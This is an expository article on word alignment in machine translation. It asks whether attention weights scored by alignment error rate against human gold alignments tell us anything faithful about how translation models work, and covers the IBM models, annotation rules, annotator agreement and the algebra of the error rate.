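# Lessons from word alignment evaluation for testing attention-based explanations of models

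## Word alignment, attention and two ways to judge an explanation

Word alignment is the task of finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Machine translation researchers have worked on it since around 1990, and their early statistical systems depended on it. Neural networks later replaced those systems and made a separate alignment step unnecessary. For every word it produces, a neural translation model gives each word of the input sentence an attention weight, and these weights sum to 1. Plotted as a grid, the weights resemble a word alignment, and people began to read them as an explanation of where each word of the translation came from.

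Researchers could already check such grids of attention weights, because they had been comparing machine alignments with human ones for years. The comparison shows how closely the weights match human alignments, but it is much less clear whether it shows anything about how the model arrived at its translation.

### What a word alignment is

The German sentence "ich habe das Buch gelesen ." can be translated as "I read the book ." (the full stop counts as a word). Word for word, the German is "I have the book read". A bilingual reader would easily link "ich" to "I", "das" to "the", "Buch" to "book" and one full stop to the other, and would link "gelesen" to "read" despite their different positions. "Habe" is harder to align because German forms this past tense with an auxiliary verb and the English here has none. A careful reader could link "habe" to "read", because "habe" and "gelesen" together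 correspond to the English verb, or could leave it unlinked.

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as any set of links, each pairing a position in one sentence with a position in the other. A six-word German sentence and a five-word English one have 30 potential links, and each can be included or left out, so the pair has 2^30 alignments, a little over a billion. Och and Ney also warn that correspondence between words is subjective, which is why their annotators may mark a link as "possible" instead of "sure". A gold alignment is one that people have made for use as a reference.

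### Alignment as a hidden variable

The best-known method for finding such links automatically comes from a group at IBM. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) built five models, now called IBM Models 1 to 5, that each give the probability of a sentence in one language given a sentence in the other. They used French and English proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, but the models use very little linguistic knowledge and can be applied to German without change.

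To translate a German sentence *g* into English, the system uses Bayes' theorem and searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of Pr(*e*) × Pr(*g*|*e*). Pr(*e*) is high when *e* is good English, and Pr(*g*|*e*) is high when *g* is a likely translation of *e*. So the translation model, Pr(*g*|*e*), generates German from English, even though the user wants the reverse.

In Model 1 the generation runs as follows. Choose a length for the German sentence, here six words. For each German position, pick one of the English positions at random, or an empty position 0 that serves for words with no partner. Then choose the German word, with a probability *t* that depends on nothing but the English word at the chosen position. The six choices of position make up the alignment *a*. Nobody observes it, and so the model adds up the probability over every alignment there could have been:

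$$\Pr(g \mid e) = \sum_{a} \Pr(g, a \mid e) = \frac{\epsilon}{(l+1)^m} \sum_{a} \prod_{j=1}^{m} t(g_j \mid e_{a_j})$$

Here *l* is the number of English words (5), *m* is the number of German words (6), and ε is a constant for the choice of length. The alignment is called a hidden variable because the model uses it to explain the data, but the data do not contain it. Six choices for each of six German words make 46,656 alignments. In Model 1 the choices are independent, so the sum factors into a product of six short sums with 36 terms in total.

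The probabilities *t* come from an iterative procedure, the EM algorithm. It starts with all of them equal. Then, for every sentence pair in the training text, it works out how likely each link is under the current values. For "Buch" and "book" that is

$$\frac{t(\text{Buch} \mid \text{book})}{\sum_{i=0}^{5} t(\text{Buch} \mid e_i)}$$

The procedure uses no human alignments. It adds up these fractional links over the whole text and computes new values of *t* from the totals. On the first pass, "Buch" is linked as strongly to "read" as to "book". But "Buch" appears with "book" much more often than with "read", so with each pass its link to "book" becomes stronger relative to its link to "read".

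The later models drop the cruder assumptions. In Model 2, the probability of a link depends on the positions of the two words. Model 3 adds fertility, the number of words a word tends to produce. In Model 4, a word's position depends on where the model has already placed related words. Models 3 and 4 assign some probability to strings that could not be sentences, and Model 5 corrects this.

A trained model of this kind can supply its most probable alignment, and Och and Ney scored such alignments against gold ones with the alignment error rate (AER), where lower is better. For an IBM model, that is a test of how good an aligner the model is. Nobody had to ask whether the links reflected the model's own workings, because the alignment is a term in the equation by which the model generates the sentence. Link "Buch" to "book", and in Model 1 the probability of "Buch" depends on "book" and on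 nothing else. (The most probable alignment is still only one of the 46,656 in the sum, so even here it leaves part of the computation out.)

### The tools around it

Most people have trained these models with GIZA++, which implements the IBM family and some additions by Och and Ney. According to Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, it remained the state of the art well into the 2010s. Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013) introduced a faster program, fast_align, in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*. It simplifies Model 2, using a single number to control how strongly links keep to the diagonal, where linked words have similar relative positions in their sentences. On a French–English text of 117 million words, it trained in 1.7 hours, compared with 17.2 hours for Model 4.

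Both programs give each word on the generated side at most one partner, so the result depends on the direction. A model that generates German from English can link both "habe" and "gelesen" to "read". A model that generates English from German can link "read" to only one German word, presumably "gelesen". Symmetrization means running both directions and combining the results. The intersection keeps only the links that appear in both runs, so it would drop "habe"–"read", while the union would keep it. Och and Ney also describe a refined method that starts with the intersection and adds neighbouring links from the union under certain conditions.

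Word alignment was mainly used for phrase-based translation, the leading approach before neural networks. A phrase-based system collects pairs of short word sequences that translate each other, such as "das Buch" and "the book", from aligned text and stores them in a table with probabilities. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into pieces, looks them up in the table and puts their translations in order.

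Researchers usually measure the quality of the translations themselves with BLEU, a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002). It counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. Against the reference "I read the book .", the output "I have read the book ." matches on five of its six words and on three of its five two-word sequences. BLEU depends only on the output, so two models that produce identical translations get identical scores even if their internal computations differ.

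### From alignment to attention

A neural translation model has no hidden alignment to sum over. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives the general form, which holds for every model of this kind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The probability of each target word depends on the source sentence *x* and on the target words before it, which form the target prefix. The prefix matters a good deal. When the decoder predicts the word after "I read the", it can use the German sentence, but anyone who knows English could guess from those three words alone that something readable comes next.

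Early neural models squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed size, and their quality fell off on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, proposed to keep a separate vector *h_j* for every source word and to give the decoder a fresh average of them at each step:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

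The weight α_ij is the share of source word *j* in the average for target word *i*. It comes from a small network *a*, whose inputs are the source word's vector and the decoder's state just before it emits the target word. Training adjusts *a* together with the rest of the model to improve translation, using no example alignments. For English to French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, adding this attention mechanism raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75.

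Bahdanau and colleagues describe this as "learning to align", a phrase from their paper's title. They call the small network an alignment model and say α_ij can be read as the probability that target word *i* is a translation of source word *j*.

### Cross-attention step by step

Most later translation models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Its decoder reads the encoded source sentence through cross-attention. Suppose again that the prefix is "I read the" and the model is about to predict the next word.

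The decoder's current state, multiplied by a learned matrix, gives a query vector. Each of the six encoded German words gives two vectors, a key and a value, through two further matrices. To score a German word, the model takes the dot product of the query with that word's key and divides it by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vector (64 in the original model, so the divisor is 8). Without the division the scores could grow so large that training would slow down badly. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, turns them into weights. The output is the sum of the six value vectors in those proportions. For all target positions at once:

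$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

With scores made up for the purpose, the calculation for the word after "I read the" could look like this:

| German word | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ich | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| habe | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| das | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Buch | 3 | 20.1 | 0.70 |
| gelesen | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
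| . | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Each such calculation is called a head. The original transformer has eight heads in each of its six decoder layers, and each head has its own matrices, so each target word has 48 columns like the last one in the table. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the decoder's running state, which also holds information from the target prefix.

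Bahdanau and colleagues note that alignment in their model is not a latent variable, unlike alignment in the IBM models. An IBM model that generates English from German would predict "book" separately from each German word and average the predictions, whereas an attention model averages the words' vectors and makes one prediction from the mixture. A link probability of 0.7 in the IBM model means a 70% chance that "Buch" alone produces the word. An attention weight of 0.7 is one vector's share of a sum that the network then processes further, and a vector with a small share could still change the result.

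Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the decoder computes attention weights before it picks the next word, so the weights cannot depend on that word. After "I", for example, the model might continue with "read", which goes with "gelesen", or with "have", which goes with "habe". A sensible alignment would differ between the two cases, but the attention weights are the same. By contrast, the IBM formula for the link between "Buch" and "book" includes the generated word "Buch".

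Koehn and Knowles (2017) point out in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that the encoder uses the context of the whole sentence to build each word's vector. A weight of 0.70 on "Buch" is therefore a weight on whatever the encoder has stored at that position, which may include something about "gelesen". They also suggest that attention has a broader role than alignment. When the model translates a verb, for instance, it may put some weight on the subject and object, because they help determine the right verb.

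### Why people read the grids as explanations

It is still easy to see why people came to read attention weights as word alignments. Bahdanau and colleagues printed grids for four sentence pairs, three of them chosen at random, with the weights as shades of grey, and recommended the grids as an intuitive way to inspect the model. The grids look right. In one of them, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the bright cells run backwards through the phrase, as French word order requires, though nobody had taught the network this. Stahlberg finds it remarkable that in an English–German grid the weight for "ist" falls on "is", although the system had been trained only to translate. The weights also have an advantage over the links from an outside program such as GIZA++, because they take part in computing the translation.

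Vaswani and colleagues wrote that a side benefit of attention could be more interpretable models. In 2019, Ding and colleagues described reading alignments from attention weights as common practice where an external aligner was unsuitable, such as when analysing a model's decisions or aligning words partway through a translation.

One of the original examples should have made people more cautious, though. The English phrase "the man" becomes "l' homme", and a person aligning the two would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But the French article depends on the noun that follows, so a translator needs to see "man" before choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". The grid has weight on both English words when the model writes "l'", and Bahdanau and colleagues rightly count this as a strength of their method. The German example is similar. A translator of "the book" has to know that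 "Buch" is neuter to choose "das" over "der" and "die". A model that puts a good deal of weight on "book" when it writes "das" will score worse against a human alignment, even though it may be doing what a good translator would do.

### Force decoding and free decoding

Comparing attention with human alignments is also difficult in practice, because a gold alignment belongs to one sentence pair and the model may produce a different translation. If the model's translation is "I have read the book .", the gold alignment for "I read the book ." doesn't cover "have". Ding and colleagues say that the best evaluation would have people align the model's output, but they found this too costly and used two substitutes.

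In force decoding, the researcher feeds the model the reference translation instead of the model's own output. If "read" follows "I" in the reference, the model is given "read" even when it assigns another word a higher probability. The researcher then compares the attention weights at each step with the gold alignment. The model may have to predict words to which it assigns low probability, and the resulting links may be noisy. In free decoding, the model generates its own translation, and automatic aligners supply the reference alignment. Ding and colleagues treated links found in both alignment directions as sure and the rest as possible. This method tests the model on its own translation, but a good score means agreement with the automatic aligners rather than with a gold alignment.

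Force decoding also affects what the weights describe. At the second word, the prefix is "I" in either case, so the weights are the same whether the model outputs "have" or the researcher forces "read". From the third word on, the prefixes differ, and the force-decoded weights describe how the model produces a sentence it might never have output on its own.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

These difficulties reflect a distinction that much of the literature had blurred. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects how the model made its prediction). An explanation can have either without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes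 the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks like nonsense.

They also invent a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

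Two of their guidelines apply to word alignment. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of how good an explanation is, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is that these tests should not use human gold labels, because an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels only show what the model should have done. Suppose the model translates the German sentence as "I bought the book ." A person aligning the two would probably link "bought" to "gelesen", because the two verbs fill the same slot. But perhaps "gelesen" had little influence, and the model produced "bought" because the phrase was common in its training text. An explanation that revealed this would be more useful than one that pointed to "gelesen", but would score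 lower against the human alignment.

They also do not accept that attention is an exception because it is part of the model. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof like any other, and give attention as their example. At the time, researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests that others had used in place of gold labels. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons alike on similar inputs to which it gives similar outputs, so the explanations should also be similar. The third, which they call the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.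 If that holds, a heatmap can be tested by erasing words. Erasing the words with the highest weights should change the output, and erasing those with the lowest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and "habe gelesen" gives a reason to hesitate, because the two words mark the tense together and it is doubtful that each makes a separate contribution.

They also argue against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always be wrong on some input, and one more counterexample teaches little. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. On that view, attention weights might be a decent guide to where "book" came from but a poor one to where "the" came from.

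If a model's weights, turned into links, match the gold alignment of the example exactly, the agreement presumably shows something about what the model computed. The German sentence reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, and nothing in the prefix "I read the" favours "book" over "letter" or "newspaper", so the information that it was a book must have come in through the weights on some position. The position of "Buch" is the natural guess, but the encoder could have copied that information to the neighbouring words, or a head other than the one under inspection could have carried it. The decoder may have predicted the final full stop from the English prefix alone, without using the weight on the German full stop. The alignment error rate would be the same in all these cases.

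## How people annotate word alignments and how far they agree

In all those cases, a person created the gold alignment by following a set of rules to link the words of two finished sentences. The rules are quite different across projects, so a link in one gold alignment doesn't always mean the same thing as a link in another.

### The Blinker rules

Many later projects borrowed from the Blinker ("bilingual linker") project at the University of Pennsylvania. *Manual Annotation of Translational Equivalence* (Melamed, 1998) describes how seven bilingual annotators linked the words of 250 pairs of French and English Bible verses. Annotators saw a verse in both languages and clicked on corresponding words, and the program drew lines between them. If a word had no counterpart, they had to link it to a bar labelled "Not Translated". The program would not show the next pair until every word in both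 languages was linked. When Melamed had tried the task himself beforehand, he had accidentally skipped a surprising number of words.

The annotators largely settled the rules themselves. Melamed gave them a short draft of the rules, compared their links on a few verses, sorted the differences by type and had four of them vote on each type. Annotators could earn a bonus of up to $200 for agreeing with the others. In the message announcing the bonus, Melamed explained that consistency mattered more to the project than correctness, since correctness is "often quite subjective for this task".

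Melamed's *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project* (1998) records the outcome of the votes. Annotators should make links as detailed as the translation allows, and link whole phrases where it doesn't allow much detail. In one verse, Noah begins "to be an husbandman" in the English and "cultiver la terre" (to farm the land) in the French. The phrases mean the same thing here, but their words don't match one by one, so the annotator links each of the four English words to each of the three French ones, making 12 links. Annotators treat idioms the same way.

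Most of the detailed rules deal with function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliaries. An article with no partner goes with its noun, so both link to the noun's translation. An extra preposition goes with its object, and both halves of the French "ne ... pas" link to "not". An auxiliary that the other language lacks goes with its main verb. Under the Blinker rules, "ich habe das Buch gelesen ." and "I read the book ." therefore have six links of equal standing, two of which join "habe" and "gelesen" to "read".

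### Sure and possible links

Och and Ney preferred to let annotators express doubt with a "possible" label, mainly for idioms, free translations and function words missing on one side. In the example, an annotator would presumably mark "ich"–"I", "das"–"the", "Buch"–"book", "gelesen"–"read" and the two full stops as sure, and "habe"–"read" as possible. An aligner then has to find the first five links, and can include or omit the sixth without penalty.

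Typically two people annotate each sentence, compare their links, and revise them where they can to resolve differences. The final sure links are those both marked as sure, and the final possible links are all those either person marked. If one annotator is sure that "habe" goes with "read" and the other leaves "habe" unlinked, the link is recorded as possible, just as it would be if both had found it ambiguous. Readers of the finished file therefore can't tell whether a possible link reflects one person's doubt or a disagreement between two confident people.

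Later projects kept the two labels but changed what they meant. Graça, Pardal and colleagues (2008), in *Building a golden collection of parallel Multi-Language Word Alignments*, label a link "sure" if the translation works in every context, and "possible" if it works only in some contexts or if the link involves a function word that the other language lacks. When their annotators disagreed, they had to agree on an answer and write it into the guidelines, rather than use "possible" to record the disagreement.

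TALP, a language technology centre in Barcelona, had three annotators align an English–Spanish set. After they had corrected their mistakes, it treated their remaining differences as equally valid and combined their annotations by vote. A sure link counts as 1, a possible link as 0 and a missing link as −1. The merged link is sure if the sum is above 1.5, absent if it is below −1.5, and possible otherwise. If two annotators were sure of "habe"–"read" and the third left it out, the sum would be 1 and the link would be possible.

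Sure and possible labels have even depended on phrase length. *Word Alignment for Languages with Scarce Resources* (Martin, Mihalcea and Pedersen, 2005) describes English–Inuktitut data in which annotators matched the smallest phrases they could. A match between two single words became a sure link, and a match between longer phrases became a block of possible links, however confident the annotators were.

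### The main test sets

Most published error rates come from a few gold sets. The best known uses French and English sentences from the Hansards, the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which Och and Ney had annotated. *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* (Fraser and Marcu, 2007) gives its counts. For a shared task, in which research groups run their systems on the same data, Mihalcea and Pedersen (*An Evaluation Exercise for Word Alignment*, 2003) used 447 Hansards sentences as test data and gave out 37 more as examples. They also added a Romanian–English set. Martin and colleagues ran a second shared task in 2005.

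The usual German–English set is RWTH Aachen's *Gold Alignment for the Europarl German-English Corpus*, whose sentences come from the European Parliament. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compares attention weights with these alignments and reports the size of the set.

| Gold set | Sentence pairs | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hansards, French–English | 484 | 4,376 sure; 19,222 possible (including the sure ones) |
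| RWTH, German–English | 508 | 10,534, of which 91% sure |
| 2003 shared task, Romanian–English | 248 | all sure |
| 2005 shared task, Romanian–English | 200 | all sure |
| 2005 shared task, English–Hindi | 90 | all sure |
| 2005 shared task, English–Inuktitut | 75 | sure and possible |
| TALP, English–Spanish | 500 | sure and possible |
| Graça and colleagues, six language pairs | 100 each | 56% to 79% sure, depending on the pair |

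Only 23% of the links in the English-French Hansards set are sure, compared with 91% in the German-English RWTH set. French is unlikely to be that much harder than German to align with English. Graça and colleagues suggest that the Hansards set has so many possible links because the "possible" label also covered disagreements between annotators. Linking every word in one phrase to every word in its translation also adds to the total, since a single pair of phrases can produce a dozen links.

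The average Hansards sentence pair has 9 sure links and about 40 links in all. The English sentences average 16 words, so more than two in five English words have no sure link. An aligner is not penalized for leaving those words unlinked. Fraser and Marcu re-annotated 110 of the sentences under the Blinker rules and produced about 21 links per sentence, all of them sure.

These sets are still in use. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, train a neural word aligner partly on human links and test it on the Hansards, Romanian–English and RWTH data, among others. They split each set between training and testing. For German–English, they use 300 of the 508 pairs for training and 208 for testing. An aligner trained this way can learn the annotators' habits and score higher on the test by reproducing them.

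People still make new gold alignments. *TAMS* (2024) includes a 1,419-word gold alignment for Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, that follows Melamed's principles. For *MockConf* (2025), Javorský, Bojar and Yvon had professional translators align seven hours of speeches with student interpreters' live translations. Their annotators marked a link as sure if the translation does not depend on context, and as possible if it needs context or a grammatical dependency to make sense.

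### How far annotators agree

Measuring agreement is less simple than it looks, because most pairs of words have no link. Take two people who annotate the example and differ only on whether to link "habe" to "read". There are 30 pairs of words, and they agree on 29 of them, or 97%. But 24 of those are pairs like "Buch" and "I" that nobody would link. Researchers therefore usually count only the links that at least one annotator drew, and compute

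$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2\,|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1| + |A_2|}$$

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two annotators' sets of links. With six links and five links, of which five are shared, this gives 10/11, or 91%.

Melamed used this formula with weights, so that a word with many links wouldn't count for more than a word with one. Graça and colleagues used it without weights, and also computed a stricter version in which the labels "sure" and "possible" have to match. Macken (2010), in *An annotation scheme and Gold Standard for Dutch-English word alignment*, had three colleagues align eight texts and compared their links with her own. One of Macken's measures is close to Melamed's. The other is kappa, which corrects for chance:

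$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement over all pairs of words and *p_e* is the agreement to expect if both people placed the same number of links at random. In the example *p_o* is 0.97 and *p_e* is 0.70, so kappa is 0.89. (Macken's version distinguishes six kinds of link, including none.)

| Study | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melamed, French–English | weighted links | about 82% |
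| | the same, content words only | about 92% |
| Graça and colleagues, first guidelines | links | 84.0% |
| | links with matching labels | 71.7% |
| Graça and colleagues, revised guidelines | links | 91.6% |
| | links with matching labels | 84.2% |
| Macken, Dutch–English | kappa | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| | weighted links | 0.84 to 0.94 |

Function words cause much of the disagreement. When Melamed removed every link that involved one, agreement rose by about ten points. Agreement also varied between pairs of annotators, from 74% to 90% on all words. In Macken's data, most of the disagreement was over paraphrases and words with no counterpart. Five of the eight texts had a kappa below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

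Agreement rose between the two measurements by Graça and colleagues, even though the second used new sentences that were longer and harder. In between, the annotators had met, gone through their differences and rewritten the guidelines. They had probably learned what to do when two answers were defensible, rather than anything new about how Portuguese corresponds to English. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study mainly of sentence alignment, makes the general point that a human reference contains one of several legitimate choices.

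For speech, where the wording diverges more, agreement can be far lower. Javorský and colleagues had two people annotate one recording, and only 24% of one annotator's links and 30% of the other's had an exact match, even ignoring labels. Those links join spans of several words, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. But this scheme allows words to be linked only if their spans are linked, so disagreements about spans also affect the word links.

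Agreement between annotators helps show what a good error rate is. If a gold alignment has only sure links, the alignment error rate is 100% minus the agreement in the first formula, so two of Melamed's annotators would have an error rate of roughly 18% against each other. Under Och and Ney's scheme, each annotator's sure links have an error rate of exactly 0% against the merged reference, because they include all of its sure links and each of them is at least a possible link in it. An attention-based alignment with an error rate of 15% would be about as good as a second person's on the first kind of reference, and clearly worse on the second.

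### Words with no counterpart

Some words correspond to nothing in the other sentence, and projects differ widely in how they handle them. Melamed told annotators to mark a word "Not Translated" if deleting it would bring the two verses closer in meaning, and to link it otherwise. For example, "And he said" at the start of an English verse is marked "Not Translated" when the French verse has nothing like it. Och and Ney's annotators left such words unlinked. For the 2003 shared task, Mihalcea and Pedersen then gave each unlinked word a default link to an empty word called NULL, while their Romanian–English annotators assigned NULL links themselves. Participants disagreed about whether these links were informative, and in 2005 Martin and colleagues removed them from the scoring.

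Graça and colleagues also leave mistranslated words unlinked. In one example, the English has "this autumn" and the Portuguese has "este semestre" (this semester), and only "this" and "este" are linked. If a model translated "this autumn" as "este semestre", it would presumably have produced "semestre" from "autumn", but an aligner that proposed this link would lose points.

In Macken's gold standard, links to nothing, which mark words with no counterpart in the other language, make up 3.9% of all links in medical reports and 9.3% in newspaper articles, where translators took more freedom.

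Unaligned words are a particular problem when comparing attention with a gold alignment. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a model puts weight somewhere even when it produces a word with no counterpart, and the gold alignment doesn't show where that weight should go. Ghader and Monz dealt with this by treating an unaligned target word as if it were linked equally to every source word. Suppose a model translates the example from English into German and produces "habe". If the annotator left "habe" unlinked, the reference for its attention weights is 0.2 on each of the five English words, including the full stop. If the annotator followed the Blinker rule, the reference is 1 on "read". The reference therefore depends on the annotator's choice even though the model's computation is the same, and the first reference gives weight to the full stop even though no annotator judged that it corresponds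 to "habe".

### What a gold link records

A gold link records an annotator's judgement that two words, or the phrases they belong to, are equivalent in a pair of finished sentences. It does not even record how a human translator got from one sentence to the other. The two Bibles in the Blinker project are both translations of other texts, and Melamed told annotators to ask whether both passages could be translations of a third, not whether one could be a translation of the other.

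The links have no direction, so the same gold alignment serves for both German-to-English and English-to-German models, even though they read different sentences and predict different words. The annotator also sees the whole translation, while a model has only the source sentence and the target prefix.

Melamed considered having annotators correct the output of an automatic aligner, which had worked well for other kinds of annotation, but decided against it because it would bias the gold standard towards a particular model. Och and Ney's annotators finished the Hansards set more than ten years before anyone used attention in a translation model. A gold alignment contains no information about any model, which makes it a fair test of aligners but means that using it to draw conclusions about how a model works requires a further assumption.

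People usually assume that a model that correctly translates "Buch" as "book" must have relied on "Buch", so a gold alignment shows where a good model should attend. This is reasonable for names, numbers and most nouns, because it's hard to see where else the right answer could come from, and annotators mostly agree on the equivalent word. Ghader and Monz found some support for the assumption in their own models. For nouns, attention closer to the human links tended to go with better word predictions, but this relationship was weak for verbs.

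The assumption is much less safe for articles, prepositions and auxiliaries. Melamed's annotators had to vote on how to link many of these, and there is no reason to expect a translation model to follow the majority. The assumption can also fail when the model mistranslates a sentence, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg excluded gold labels from tests of faithfulness.

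## Alignment error rate and whether it predicted translation quality

Researchers score an alignment against a gold one by counting links. Och and Ney's alignment error rate (AER) became the standard way of turning the counts into a single number. Within a few years, researchers who wanted to build better translation systems were asking whether aligners with lower AER led to better translations. Their answers matter for anyone who scores attention weights in the same way, because they checked what a low AER predicts instead of assuming it.

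### Precision, recall and the error rate

Let *A* be the links that an aligner proposes, *S* the sure links in the gold alignment, and *P* all the gold links, sure and possible together. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap P|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Precision is the share of proposed links that appear in the gold alignment under either label. Recall is the share of sure links that the aligner found. AER is 0 when the aligner finds every sure link and proposes nothing outside *P*, and 1 when none of its links match. Many papers report it as a percentage. To score a whole test set, researchers add up the counts over all sentences before dividing, which gives sentences with many links more influence.

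Suppose a neural model translates "ich habe das Buch gelesen ." as "I read the book .", and a researcher links each English word to the German position with the highest attention weight. The gold alignment has five sure links, plus "habe"–"read" as a possible one. Translation models usually also read a special token that marks the end of the source sentence. Here "I", "read" and "book" have their highest weights on "ich", "gelesen" and "Buch", but "the" and the English full stop have theirs on the end token. Annotators linked nothing to that token because it isn't a word.

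The researcher now has to decide whether to count the two links to the token as wrong or drop them. If they count as wrong, *A* has five members, three of them correct, and the AER is 1 − (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.40. If the researcher drops them, *A* has three members and the AER is 1 − (3 + 3)/(3 + 5) = 0.25. Dropping the links lowers the AER by more than a third, even though the model, its weights and the gold alignment are the same in both cases.

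### When an extra link lowers the error rate

A little algebra shows what is going on. Each proposed link adds 1 to the denominator of the fraction. It also adds some credit to the numerator: 2 if it is a sure link (because it is in both *S* and *P*), 1 if it is only a possible link, and 0 if it is wrong. Write *c* for the total credit and *n* for |*A*| + |*S*|, so that 1 − AER = *c*/*n*. Adding a link with credit *k* improves the score when

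$$\frac{c+k}{n+1} > \frac{c}{n} \iff nk > c \iff k > \frac{c}{n} = 1 - \text{AER}$$

So adding a link lowers the error rate exactly when its credit *k* is greater than the current 1 − AER. The same holds for a batch of links, with their average credit in place of *k*.

In the version of the example with three links, 1 − AER is 0.75. Adding "das"–"the", with a credit of 2, lowers the AER from 0.25 to 0.11. Adding "habe"–"read" instead, with a credit of 1, lowers it to 0.22. Adding one of the links to the end token instead, with a credit of 0, raises it to 0.33.

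Since 1 − AER is never above 1, adding a missing sure link always lowers AER. Adding a possible link also lowers it, unless AER is already 0, in which case it makes no difference. But an aligner can't see the labels and has to guess. If 1 − AER is 0.90 and the gold alignment has only sure links, a correct link adds 2 to the numerator of 1 − AER, so a link is worth proposing when it has a better than 45% chance of being correct. If the link could at best be a possible one, a correct guess adds only 1, and the chance has to be above 90%. When a gold alignment has many possible links, it is therefore sensible for an aligner to leave out many links that are probably correct.

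### Whether it pays to guess few links

Fraser and Marcu compare AER with an older way of combining precision and recall, the F-measure:

$$F = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\alpha}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\text{recall}}}$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and values below 0.5 give more weight to recall. With α at 0.5 the measure is balanced, and it falls when precision and recall are far apart. If every gold link is sure, 1 − AER and the balanced F-measure are the same number. If some links are only possible, they can differ, as Fraser and Marcu show with two invented alignments, scored against a gold alignment with 100 sure links:

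| | Alignment X | Alignment Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Sure links found | 50 | 25 |
| Links that are only possible | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong links | 50 | 25 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AER | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced F-measure | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The two alignments have the same AER because one sure link adds as much credit as two possible links. Alignment Y has 25 fewer sure links and 50 more possible ones than the other alignment, so both have a total credit of 100.

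Fraser and Marcu correctly conclude that AER does not penalize an imbalance between precision and recall. But their further claim, that an aligner can therefore get a good AER "by simply guessing very few alignment links", doesn't follow from the example, where both alignments have 100 links, and is wrong as a general claim. Leaving out a correct link never lowers the AER. An aligner that proposed only "Buch"–"book" for the German example would have perfect precision but an AER of 0.67.

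What does pay is leaving out doubtful links, and on the Hansards set this matters a great deal. Goutte, Yamada and Gaussier (2004), in *Aligning words using matrix factorisation*, point out that an aligner could get a perfect AER of 0 there by proposing exactly the sure links and leaving all other words unlinked. They had developed a method that links every word, and compared it with the intersection of two runs of IBM Model 4 on 447 Hansards sentences:

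| | Intersection | Method that links every word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure links found | 90.0% | 95.1% |
| All gold links found | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Precision | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| AER | 0.057 | 0.118 |

The method that links every word found more gold links of both kinds than the intersection did, but had twice the error rate. These percentages imply that it proposed about 50% more links. About 60% of the additional links were in the gold alignment, most of them only as possible links. The additional links had an average credit of about 0.67, and would have needed more than 0.94 to lower the AER.

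Taking the highest attention weight for each target word produces a link for every word, as Goutte and colleagues' method does, whether or not the annotators were sure of one.

### Making alignments worse on purpose

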